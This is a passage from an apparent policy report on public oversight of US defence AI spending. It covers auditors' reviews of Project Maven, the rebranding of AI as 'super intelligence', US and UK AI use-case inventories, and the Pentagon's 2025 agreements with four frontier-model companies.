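Gaps in the official data add to the uncertainty. Other transaction agreements (OTAs) are not contracts in the strict sense, so Leadership Connect's collection may leave them out. If it does, the analysis could miss a great deal. The Pentagon obligated over $18 billion through OTAs for all purposes in fiscal 2024 alone, two and a half times what Denford and colleagues found for AI over 30 months. USAspending.gov would not have filled the gap, because it was missing many OTAs. The analysis also credits each contract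 to its main contractor, and subaward reports are too incomplete for outsiders to trace the money reliably to the companies that build the models.

### When "artificial intelligence" becomes "super intelligence"

Searches like these depend on officials continuing to use the same words. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in September 2026 that President Trump was trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", a term that already had a technical meaning. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at almost everything. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" by November, although some experts considered the new term more aspirational than accurate.

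On 13 November the Pentagon announced that it had renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which is based on the announcement, reports that the office now provides "SI tools" and aims for an "SI-First" military. Existing programmes and calls for bids were to continue under the new name, which would appear across the Pentagon's digital systems over the following weeks.

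If Denford and colleagues repeated their search in 2028 with the same terms, they would miss any contract described only as "SI-enabled logistics". The results might then show AI spending falling while it was rising. Adding "SI" to the search would catch more of these contracts, but also unrelated ones, because the letters also stand for "systems integration". The new term could also mislead readers who know only its technical meaning, because a contract for "super intelligence" might be for an ordinary program that sorts maintenance records.

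The Pentagon created the Chief Digital and AI Office in late 2021 by merging several organisations, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to MeriTalk. The office has changed names more than once, so tracing its work over a decade means searching for at least three names. The Pentagon also redesigned the office's website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts were urging the office to publish the kind of information its predecessor had supplied.

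Programme numbers are often a better guide than names. In April 2026 the Pentagon gave programme 0305248J two different titles in the same budget. It appears as the Joint Staff's "Office of the Chief Data Officer" in the research list and as the "Office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer" in the justification book. A search for "artificial intelligence" would find it only in the justification book, but a search for the number would find it in both. Contract numbers also help researchers follow a purchase after officials rewrite its description. Neither kind of number helps much when the Pentagon moves work to a new programme or contract, as it seems to have done with part of Alpha-1.

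## Audits of defence AI by inspectors general and the GAO

Budget papers and contract records seldom show whether officials checked what a supplier delivered, but auditors can find out. The Pentagon's inspector general and the GAO have examined military AI, and their public reports contain much about how the Pentagon buys and manages it but very little about how well it works.

### What auditors can see

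The DoD Inspector General's staff could read the kind of Maven files that the Pentagon had withheld from The Intercept. For *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), they obtained work statements, progress reports, invoices and the Maven team's presentations to senior officials, and interviewed the people who managed the contracts.

The GAO has similar access. Its staff reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at the Pentagon for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The public has no equivalent list because the Pentagon, unlike most of the executive branch, does not have to publish an inventory of its AI.

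Congress influences what the GAO examines. Committee reports on defence bills called for its 2022 and 2023 reviews of Pentagon AI, and Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis requested the 2026 report. An inspector general can also start a project without a request. The Maven evaluation followed up on a classified November 2019 evaluation of the same project.

Auditors may still need officials' help to find cases. The GAO looked for examples at civilian agencies in published inventories and the news. At the Pentagon, it reviewed the classified list with officials from two of the department's offices and then chose four projects. It warns that its sample does not represent federal AI purchases in general.

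### How a restricted finding becomes a public report

The Maven evaluation contains controlled unclassified information (CUI), so the inspector general had to decide what to make public. The part of the Pentagon under review first read the report and could propose restrictions. The inspector general's staff considered its comments when marking each paragraph as unclassified or CUI.

Many of the CUI paragraphs in the public copy are missing text. According to one passage, developers repeated "this rapid iteration process" every six months and improved the algorithm each time, but the description of the process is missing. The contracts' codenames remain, so Jack Poulson could check them against his own list.

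The GAO issued a sensitive report on the Pentagon's AI strategy in February 2022 and, the next month, a public version that left out whatever the Pentagon considered sensitive. The Pentagon therefore had a large say in what outsiders learned about it from the audit.

Other reports stay classified. The inspector general publicly lists the title of the 2019 Maven evaluation and directs readers to file a FOIA request for the rest. The joint evaluation of AI at the NSA was also classified. In June 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced an "Evaluation of a Classified Program" whose objective is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerns AI.

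### Maven's contracts

The 2022 evaluation covered the three ECS Federal contracts, a contract with MORSE Corporation, and an agreement with a group of universities led by Carnegie Mellon. The evaluators assessed whether officials had monitored the work as procurement rules and the contracts required.

The auditors concluded that officials had monitored the contractor's work on Project Maven. Maven's chief acted as technical monitor, the person who checks a contractor's work in detail. He and the Army official responsible for the contracts met the contractor every week to review progress and spending. The team also checked how the algorithms performed in each round of testing.

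The one significant weakness the DoD Inspector General found was that the Maven team had never formally written down its methods. Maven was about to move to another part of the Pentagon, and its knowledge of how to supervise AI developers could have been lost as people left. The inspector general recommended that the team document its procedures. Maven's chief supplied a standard operating procedure and an acquisition guide before the report came out, so the inspector general closed the recommendation.

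The second recommendation was that the Pentagon's acquisition office consider whether other programmes should adopt Maven's methods. The office agreed to do so, but argued that AI project teams need freedom to change their performance measures as they learn. The recommendation was still open when the report came out in January 2022.

The GAO's 2026 report reviewed the part of Maven that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now runs. Agency officials said the Pentagon had first funded the project without well-defined requirements because it wanted results quickly. They learned that they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables without clear requirements in the contracts. The agency is now adding performance requirements before it awards follow-on contracts.

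The two accounts are compatible. The inspector general was mainly checking compliance, and an official can monitor a contract faithfully even if it requires too little of the supplier. The GAO also does not identify the early contracts that caused problems, so they may not be the ones the inspector general examined.

### Strategy, inventory and guidance

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reviewed nine Pentagon strategies and plans for AI. These documents did not fully describe the resources the Pentagon would need or the risks of adopting AI. The Pentagon had also begun an inventory of its AI work, but it had no overall plan for completing the inventory, and the first version left out classified activities.

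The Pentagon accepted all seven of the GAO's recommendations, and the GAO has since closed six as implemented. One of the six called for a plan for the inventory, and the GAO closed it after the Pentagon provided a high-level roadmap with estimated completion dates. The closure therefore doesn't show that a complete inventory exists.

The GAO also recommended a roadmap for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. The Pentagon stopped supporting the platform and adopted alternatives. The GAO closed that recommendation too, reasoning that the department now had a way to track the work.

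The remaining open recommendation concerns how responsibilities are divided within the Pentagon. The department's AI office issued a charter in November 2024 but not the more detailed directive that was supposed to follow. The Pentagon reorganised the office in August 2025 and ordered changes to the charter. In August 2026 officials told the GAO they expected to finish by April 2027, five years after the report.

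The Pentagon has also been slow to write rules for buying AI. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO asked 13 private companies what they consider when they buy AI. Their answers included data rights and intellectual property, which determine what a customer may do with a supplier's software and its results. Some Pentagon offices had written informal advice on these points, but the department as a whole had no guidance on buying AI and no timetable for writing any.

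The GAO recommended that the Pentagon issue guidance for the whole department, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then write their own. The Pentagon agreed and planned to publish its guidance by September 2024. All four recommendations were still open in April 2026. A delay in the department's guidance can hold up the other three, since the services are supposed to wait for it.

The GAO also found, according to FEDweek, that the Pentagon had not made anyone responsible for defining and identifying its AI workforce. Without a definition, the department can't easily tell whether it has enough people who understand the systems it is buying.

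### The April 2026 report

The GAO's most detailed public account of defence AI purchases is in a report on five agencies: the Pentagon, the Departments of Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and Commerce, and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's shared purchasing. Auditors studied a total of 13 AI acquisitions in depth at all of these agencies except Commerce. They read 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025.

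The four Pentagon projects were Maven; NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot; Cyclops, targeting software for the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle; and Project Linchpin, which provides infrastructure and testing services for Army AI.

The report contains some facts that contract databases would not have revealed. One supplier proposed charging the Army about $300,000 per vehicle per year to license AI for the XM-30, or more than $500 million a year for the whole fleet, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected the offer, so there was no award notice, and an outsider would have found the proposal very hard to discover.

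The main finding was that the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the GSA did not systematically record what they learned from buying AI. Veterans Affairs, for example, abandoned a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because the improvement did not justify the cost. Officials did not document the lessons, even though the department had several similar projects.

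Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They did not document what they had told the supplier about the problem, and FEMA kept the supplier for another year.

The GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require its staff to collect such lessons and share them through a GSA website, and all four agreed. The GAO still listed all four recommendations as open in July 2026, but this was only three months after publication, too soon to conclude that the agencies were ignoring them.

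The report contains little about frontier models. It mentions that the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies in July 2025, but those agreements came too late for the main sample.

### Other recent audits

Some audits from 2025 and 2026 affect AI without focusing on it. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes a GAO report on weapons testing policies. The GAO found that these policies did not fully follow good practices, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting user feedback, and made 13 recommendations. The same practices matter for AI models, which may change after delivery.

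In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) published an audit of the Pentagon's Advancing Analytics repository, a central data store. The auditors examined the controls meant to keep data reliable as it moves between systems. Bad data can make an AI tool unreliable, but an audit of these controls does not measure the tool's accuracy.

AI does not appear to be among the GAO's most urgent concerns about the Pentagon. The GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) identifies 53 recommendations that deserve the department's particular attention. It highlights military readiness, weapons acquisition and modernisation, and financial management, but does not single out AI.

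### How far the audits reach

The table compares the evidence behind the four main audits.

| Subject | Auditor and year | Main evidence | Recommendations open at last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven contracts | DoD Inspector General, 2022 | Contract files, progress reports, interviews | 1 of 2 (January 2022) |
| AI strategy and inventory | GAO, 2022 | Strategies, laws, interviews, a survey of the department | 1 of 7 (August 2026) |
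| Guidance on buying AI | GAO, 2023 | Pentagon documents, interviews, answers from 13 companies | 4 of 4 (April 2026) |
| AI acquisitions | GAO, 2026 | 44 contracts and agreements, programme documents, interviews | 4 of 4 (July 2026) |

None of these four audits describes auditors testing a model's capabilities or safeguards themselves. The Maven evaluation came closest to assessing performance, but its evaluators only checked that Maven's chief had reviewed reports on how the algorithms did in tests. The public version gives no error rates. Classified audits, most obviously the 2019 Maven evaluation, may have gone further.

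In an earlier audit, from June 2020, the inspector general reported that four parts of the Pentagon and two contractors had not consistently applied security controls to the data behind their AI projects. Those controls are meant to keep intruders and disloyal staff away from the data, not to stop a model from identifying the wrong target or following a harmful instruction.

Auditors would have difficulty testing models even if they had the staff. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that develops technical standards, told the GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because the systems vary so much. An auditor would have to design a test for each system, ideally with data that the supplier had never seen. The GSA tests leading models for its chatbot service, but it does so as a buyer, partly to decide whether new versions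 are worth their higher prices. The GAO reports that these tests take place but gives no scores.

An auditor who finds that a contract gives an agency no right to require testing of an AI tool can't tell the public how good the tool is, but may help the next buyer get that right. FEMA, for example, used an existing contract to buy a generative AI tool that helps communities plan for disasters, because writing a new one would have taken too long. The existing terms did not let it require the supplier to test the tool after the award.

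### The dismissal of the inspectors general

Inspectors general depend on legal protection more than the GAO does because they work inside the agencies they audit. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's Robert Storch. The White House cited "changing priorities" in a two-sentence email to them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

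The president can remove an inspector general but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons", according to Law & Crime. Congress tightened these rules in 2022, after Trump had dismissed inspectors general during his first term by citing only a loss of confidence. He gave neither the notice nor the reasons when he dismissed inspectors general in January 2025.

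Storch and seven others sued in February. Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September that the dismissals were illegal, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors. Reinstatement required them to show irreparable harm, and Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her view that losing 30 days of work did not qualify. The president could dismiss them again after giving proper notice. The Senate had also confirmed some of their successors by then, according to FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*.

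Reyes left open whether the notice rule is constitutional and paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Supreme Court sided with the president on 29 June 2026. CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports that the decision overturned a precedent that had let Congress protect members of certain independent agencies from dismissal at will.

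*Slaughter* probably helps the administration, but it does not obviously settle the inspectors' case, because the law on inspectors general only requires the president to wait and explain before removing one. That is a much weaker restriction than the one in *Slaughter*. In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a decision on the law without a trial. The inspectors could still receive back pay.

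Critics see the dismissals as a threat to independent oversight. Mark Greenblatt, the dismissed inspector general of the Interior Department, had chaired the council to which all federal inspectors general belong. In *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs*, Greenblatt (2025) called the dismissals "deeply troubling" as well as illegal. An inspector general who could be dismissed suddenly has a reason to avoid subjects that would embarrass the White House, which could easily include a favoured AI programme.

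The Pentagon had no Senate-confirmed inspector general for almost 11 months. Platte Moring took over on 22 December 2025 (DoD Inspector General, *Platte Moring Assumes the Role of Department of Defense Inspector General*, 2025). He had previously been a deputy general counsel in the defence secretary's office (ExecutiveGov, *Platte Moring Sworn In as New DOW Inspector General*). That background gives him useful knowledge of the department, but it may also make critics doubt his independence from it. The office has continued to publish audits and announce new ones under him. It is much harder to tell whether it has avoided any subjects, because its website does not show audits that were never started.

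### New rules for complaints

In a memo on 30 September 2025, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered changes to how the Pentagon's inspectors general handle complaints. Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) reported that they must assess whether a complaint is credible within seven working days and update the people involved every 14 days. They must also track people who complain repeatedly. The Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog* reported that the memo also ends anonymous complaints. Hegseth told the armed services to explore using AI, with human oversight, to meet the seven-day limit.

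Hegseth said the process had been "weaponized, putting complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat", according to Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025). Some current and former officials agreed, telling Reuters that people use complaints to settle scores, since an open case can delay a promotion or retirement. One official expected that fewer frivolous complaints would leave investigators more time for important ones.

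House Oversight Democrats objected that the deadlines were unreasonable and possibly unlawful, and that the memo created new hurdles for whistleblowers. In a news story reposted by Tully Legal, a defence official said the changes showed "hostility to a complex process". The extra updates could reduce the number of investigations, according to the same story. The memo came out while the inspector general was investigating Hegseth's own handling of classified material, according to ABC News (2025).

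The memo concerns administrative investigations, which usually look into the conduct of individuals, so it does not directly change how the office audits an AI programme. It could still affect what auditors hear about. For example, an engineer who suspects that a supplier has exaggerated a model's test results might well keep quiet if they had to give their name and an investigator had only seven working days to judge a technical claim.

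## Government inventories of AI systems in the United States and United Kingdom

An AI use-case inventory is a government agency's published list of the AI systems it uses or is developing. Most American civilian agencies must publish one every year, and British departments contribute to a single public register. Anyone can browse an inventory and find a system they had never heard of, whereas a FOIA requester has to know enough about a record to describe it. Both countries' inventories leave out most defence and intelligence AI.

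### The American inventories

President Trump first required federal agencies to keep AI inventories through Executive Order 13960 in December 2020. Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later, in the defence act for fiscal 2023. The U.S. Code's *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2022) requires the inventories to begin within 60 days of 23 December 2022 and continue for five years. Unless Congress renews it, the statutory requirement will lapse in early 2028, leaving only the executive order, which a president can revoke.

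President Trump kept the inventories when he revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The current rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Its memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) requires each agency to update its inventory at least once a year, submit it to OMB and post a public version. Each agency's chief AI officer maintains the inventory.

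Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an inventory entry may have to state the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its stage of development, the date it went live, the supplier and the data used to train or test it. Agencies must also say whether the system involves personal information.

Agencies must answer nine more questions about each deployed system that is "high-impact", meaning that its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The questions cover topics such as testing, independent review, staff training and how people can appeal. Most are multiple choice, so an agency can report that it has tested a system without giving the results. There is no field for an error rate or for the name of the underlying model.

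Agencies can report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. This avoids thousands of trivial entries, but the inventories therefore contain little about how officials use general-purpose chatbots. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. An agency could report most of that use in a few lines on a standard list.

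OMB reviews the submissions against its required fields, but its instructions do not provide for anyone outside the government to verify them. Each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact and which entries to withhold.

### What the American rules exclude

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit or publish an inventory. Other agencies can leave out AI that is part of a national security system, a term that broadly covers computer systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons, and those that handle classified information. They can also leave out basic and applied research, unless it is meant to produce a tool for the agency.

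An agency can withhold an entry from the public version of its AI inventory on the same grounds as under the Freedom of Information Act. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory*, for example, leaves out some uses that the department considers law-enforcement sensitive. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. The Office of Management and Budget forbids agencies from withholding an entry to prevent embarrassment or hide a violation of law.

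In a footnote to the memo, OMB says that national security systems "are governed through other policy" and cites the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, its directive on autonomous weapons and the ethical principles of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Those policies are a reason not to impose a second set of safety rules on the same systems, but they do not explain why the public should have no list of the systems. The 2024 national security framework required inventories, but these were not meant for publication either.

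The Pentagon's argument for withholding its Maven files would be a better reason, since a complete inventory would combine scattered facts for an adversary. It is persuasive for targeting software, but much weaker for a tool that sorts job applications or schedules hospital appointments. Civilian agencies already have to separate sensitive details from the rest, and the Pentagon could do the same for its ordinary office and health systems.

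The Pentagon publishes no AI inventory, but it must disclose any waiver of a safeguard, such as testing, for a high-impact system outside the national security category. An agency's chief AI officer can grant these waivers, but must then publish a summary of each one with a justification. OMB exempts only the intelligence agencies from this requirement.

### Early checks

The first inventories were poor. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University found that about half or more of the federal agencies they examined had not published an inventory. Some of those agencies may have had no AI to report, but an outsider could not distinguish them from agencies that had ignored the order to publish one. Agencies without AI now have to post a notice saying so.

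In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and told 15 of them to add required information or correct their data. The review did not cover the Pentagon, which the GAO had examined separately.

The Stanford researchers mainly looked for missing inventories, while the GAO examined the contents of the ones it had. Neither approach would reliably find a system that an agency had left out of its inventory.

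### The 2025 inventory

In April 2026, OMB published the combined inventory for 2025, which has 3,611 entries. News reports and researchers disagree about how fast the total grew.

| Inventory year | Entries |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 |
| 2024, first count | 1,757 |
| 2024, after late submissions | 2,133 |
| 2025 | 3,611 |

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported a 105 per cent rise in federal AI use cases, measured from the first count for 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a rise of 69 per cent from the later 2024 count, which is the fairer comparison. Global Government Forum counts 56 agencies and Brookings counts 41, possibly because the higher figure includes agencies that listed no individual systems.

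Even 69 per cent overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much. It had started to include research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the total rose by about 51 per cent, and some of that increase probably also came from better reporting.

The entries vary in quality. Some offices listed statistical programming languages as AI, sometimes more than once, while others did not list them. According to Brookings, most entries do not indicate whether the agency or a contractor developed the system. More than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact systems lack at least some of the required information about safeguards.

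The definition of high-impact AI also changed between the two years. The Biden administration's rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the Trump administration's cover AI that is a "principal basis" for one. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two inventories and found that 175 of the systems previously considered risky were still classified as high-impact, but 32 were not. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department tools for law enforcement.

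Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. According to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts*, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied the new test to ELITE, a tool that helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) choose which neighbourhoods to raid. DHS decided that ELITE was not high-impact because officers do not base significant decisions mainly on its output. The narrower test spares agencies paperwork for minor tools, but a system can influence who gets arrested without being the main reason for any one arrest.

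The next inventories may have a different title. The Commerce Department now calls its list the *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory* in response to an executive order of 29 September 2026.

### One entry: Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people. The news site 404 Media revealed the app before DHS added an ICE entry for it to its *AI Use Case Inventory* in January 2026, FedScoop reported.

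| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Stage | Deployed |
| High-impact | Yes |
| Start date | 20 May 2025 |
| Supplier | NEC, through Customs and Border Protection (CBP) |
| Personal information | Yes |
| Testing before deployment | In progress |
| Impact assessment | In progress |
| Independent review | In progress |
| Appeal process | In progress |

According to this entry, the app captures faces, fingerprints and identity documents and sends them to CBP, which compares them with government records and returns possible matches. ICE does not own the models and did not train or test them. A contract search for ICE and NEC would probably have found nothing, because ICE has no contract with NEC for this work.

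ICE had been using the app for about eight months when DHS reported that testing "before deployment" was still under way. DHS disclosed this itself, in a form that officials had to fill in. The form's answer about staff training seems to be a mistake, since it repeats the answer about monitoring protocols.

The entry omits how often the app identifies the wrong person, how many people officers have scanned and what an officer should do if a match conflicts with someone's documents. Campaign groups have since reported more than 100,000 uses, according to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*. They also allege that ICE officials have treated a match as definitive even when the person had a birth certificate showing American citizenship. ICE refers readers to a separate CBP entry for details of the models. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition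 app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* criticised DHS for scattering information about its most consequential systems in this way while describing its office tools plainly.

### Missing and changing entries

FOIA lawsuits have provided a rare check on whether the DHS inventory is complete. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) describes internal records that three advocacy groups obtained by suing. ICE was running roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, but the public inventory listed only 23. The groups' 2026 report counted more than 60 DHS uses on an undisclosed internal inventory.

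DHS may not have broken the rules, because it is allowed to withhold sensitive entries and some tools may fall outside the definitions. The public total can still be badly misleading. The 2024 inventory omitted almost half of ICE's tools, and readers could not tell how many were missing.

Entries can also disappear. FedScoop reported that the FBI's use of Amazon's image-recognition software appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the next one. The absence alone does not show whether the FBI had stopped using the software or only stopped listing it.

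DHS changed many entries in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline for agencies to make high-impact systems comply with the safeguards or stop using them. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new list with January's. The department had filled in most of the missing answers about safeguards, but CBP had downgraded a system for checking travellers' identities and deleted its earlier answers without explanation. ICE had moved a licence-plate reader that went live in September 2025 back to "pilot", a status that exempts it from most of the safeguards.

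The update also showed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. In January DHS had listed it as not yet deployed. Such corrections are useful, but an outsider can spot them only by comparing the new list with a saved copy of the old one.

### The British register

The British government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools, in November 2021. Completed records go into a public register on the government's website. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact with the public directly. It is therefore narrower than the American inventories, which also cover many internal tools.

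A British record usually contains more explanation than an American entry. It starts with a short description for the public, followed by a longer section on who is responsible for the tool, how staff use its output, what data it relies on, how the model works and what risks the department has identified. Departments write most of this as prose, so a record can run to several pages.

Publication was voluntary at first, and few public bodies took part. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024, by policy rather than law. By late November *The Guardian* could find only nine records, none of them for AI used by the Home Office, the police or the welfare system. Departments published more in December, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025. More followed during 2025, but the early numbers were very low for a government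 already using algorithms in immigration and benefits.

Freedom of information requests revealed some of what was missing from the UK register. In 2024 the campaign group Privacy International published Home Office documents, obtained through such requests, about a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends people for immigration officers to consider for enforcement action. The tool was not on the register at the time, so the public learned how it worked only through these requests. The documents showed that officials had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. Critics argued that this would encourage staff to approve recommendations without much thought. The Home Office replied that a person reviews every recommendation.

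### Security bodies and British FOI law

The register's exemptions largely follow those in the Freedom of Information Act 2000, including the ones for national security, defence and law enforcement. A department can use them to leave out a whole record or only the sensitive parts.

Parliament excluded Britain's three main intelligence agencies from the Freedom of Information Act: MI5, the domestic security service; MI6, which gathers intelligence abroad; and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. A British requester therefore cannot make a valid request to GCHQ, whereas an American can send one to the NSA and sue if it refuses, as the ACLU did.

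A requester can't easily get the same information from another department either. Section 23 of the Act exempts anything that the intelligence agencies supplied or that relates to them. This exemption is absolute, so officials don't have to consider whether disclosure would be in the public interest. If the Home Office held a GCHQ evaluation of a language model, it could withhold all of it and would usually refuse to confirm that the evaluation was in its files.

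The Act covers the Ministry of Defence but not the special forces. The ministry can withhold other military information under exemptions for defence and national security, but both require it to weigh the public interest in disclosure. A requester therefore has a better chance of obtaining a document about Army logistics software than one about a GCHQ tool.

When the UK government proposed the freedom of information law in 1997, it argued that the intelligence agencies could not work effectively if the law applied to their operations. Even a refusal might reveal something if an agency had to give different reasons for different requests. The argument is strong for operations and sources but weaker for an agency's general rules on using AI, which GCHQ has sometimes chosen to discuss publicly, including in a 2021 paper on the ethics of AI.

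### How the two systems compare

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Most civilian uses of AI, including internal tools and pilots | Tools that significantly affect or interact with the public |
| Size | 3,611 entries for 2025 | 33 records in January 2025, with more since |
| Detail | Short answers, many of them multiple choice | Longer explanations of the tool and its risks |
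| Legal basis | Statute, executive order and budget-office rules | Government policy |
| Checks | OMB review, occasional GAO audits | Government review, parliamentary scrutiny |
| Defence | Pentagon exempt | Exemptions for sensitive tools |
| Intelligence agencies | Exempt from inventories but subject to FOIA | Outside FOI law |

The American system is much better for finding out that a civilian tool exists, because it covers more kinds of AI and has a legal deadline. The British template is better for understanding a tool once a department has published a record. Neither government routinely penalises a department for leaving something out. OMB can order an agency to stop using a high-impact system that lacks the required safeguards, but that power is of little use if the agency has decided the system is not high-impact.

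In practice, British rules exempt most of what an outsider would want to know about military AI, even though the Ministry of Defence does not have the Pentagon's blanket exemption from publishing. The Pentagon's classified list of more than 200 AI activities shows that a defence ministry can compile an inventory. Proposed public defence registers would require ministries to publish part of theirs.

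## The Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

The Pentagon publishes no inventory of its AI, so outsiders have to rely on contracts to learn how it deals with the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced agreements with four of these companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept sued for the documents and published its findings in September 2026. By then, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic had brought other records before a court.

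### The announcement and the money

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) announced awards to the four companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The office said this work would cover "a variety of mission areas" but did not specify which models it would use or for what tasks (CDAO, 2025).

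OpenAI's award had already appeared in the Pentagon's daily contract bulletin in June. The Department of Defense described it as an other transaction agreement (OTA) for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". The notice valued the agreement at $200 million, but the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 at the time, about 1 per cent. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the official database entry, lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999. Anyone who searched the database for AI awards above $10 million would therefore have missed it.

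Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the military's cyberwarfare command had awarded OpenAI $3.5 million, about 75 per cent more than the Pentagon had committed under the "$200 million" deal. The only earlier discussion of the award he found was a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis company. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* describes the award only as "AI PLATFORM TRAINING", which probably means teaching staff to use AI tools.

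### What the lawsuit produced

In 2018 the Pentagon withheld all 5,000 pages it found in response to The Intercept's request about Project Maven. To get records of the four 2025 agreements, The Intercept went to court with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes them as paperwork for the agreements and their later amendments, much of it heavily redacted. The group has posted the files online, so anyone can check the reporting against them.

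All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision, under which the Pentagon may give the companies test data for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on "responsible AI". Staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations.

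Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how far the leading AI companies collaborate with the Pentagon. Under the provision, the companies advise on a strategy for buying their own products, a role the 2025 announcement did not mention. Goodfriend also described engineers building systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The passages Biddle quotes support the claim of close collaboration, but they refer to warfighting and intelligence analysis in general terms and do not mention targeting.

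The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers that their next models might pose. The reason given in the contracts is that AI developers have a clear view of what is coming. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. She said their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and had favoured speculative risks that suited them. Developers do know things about unreleased models that nobody else does, but a buyer who hears about risks only from the seller cannot tell what the seller left out. The released files are contract papers, so they show that the companies owe the Pentagon these forecasts but not what the forecasts contain, though a requester could now ask for them by name.

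All four agreements also share a passage about refining frontier models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Later amendments added items the companies had to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

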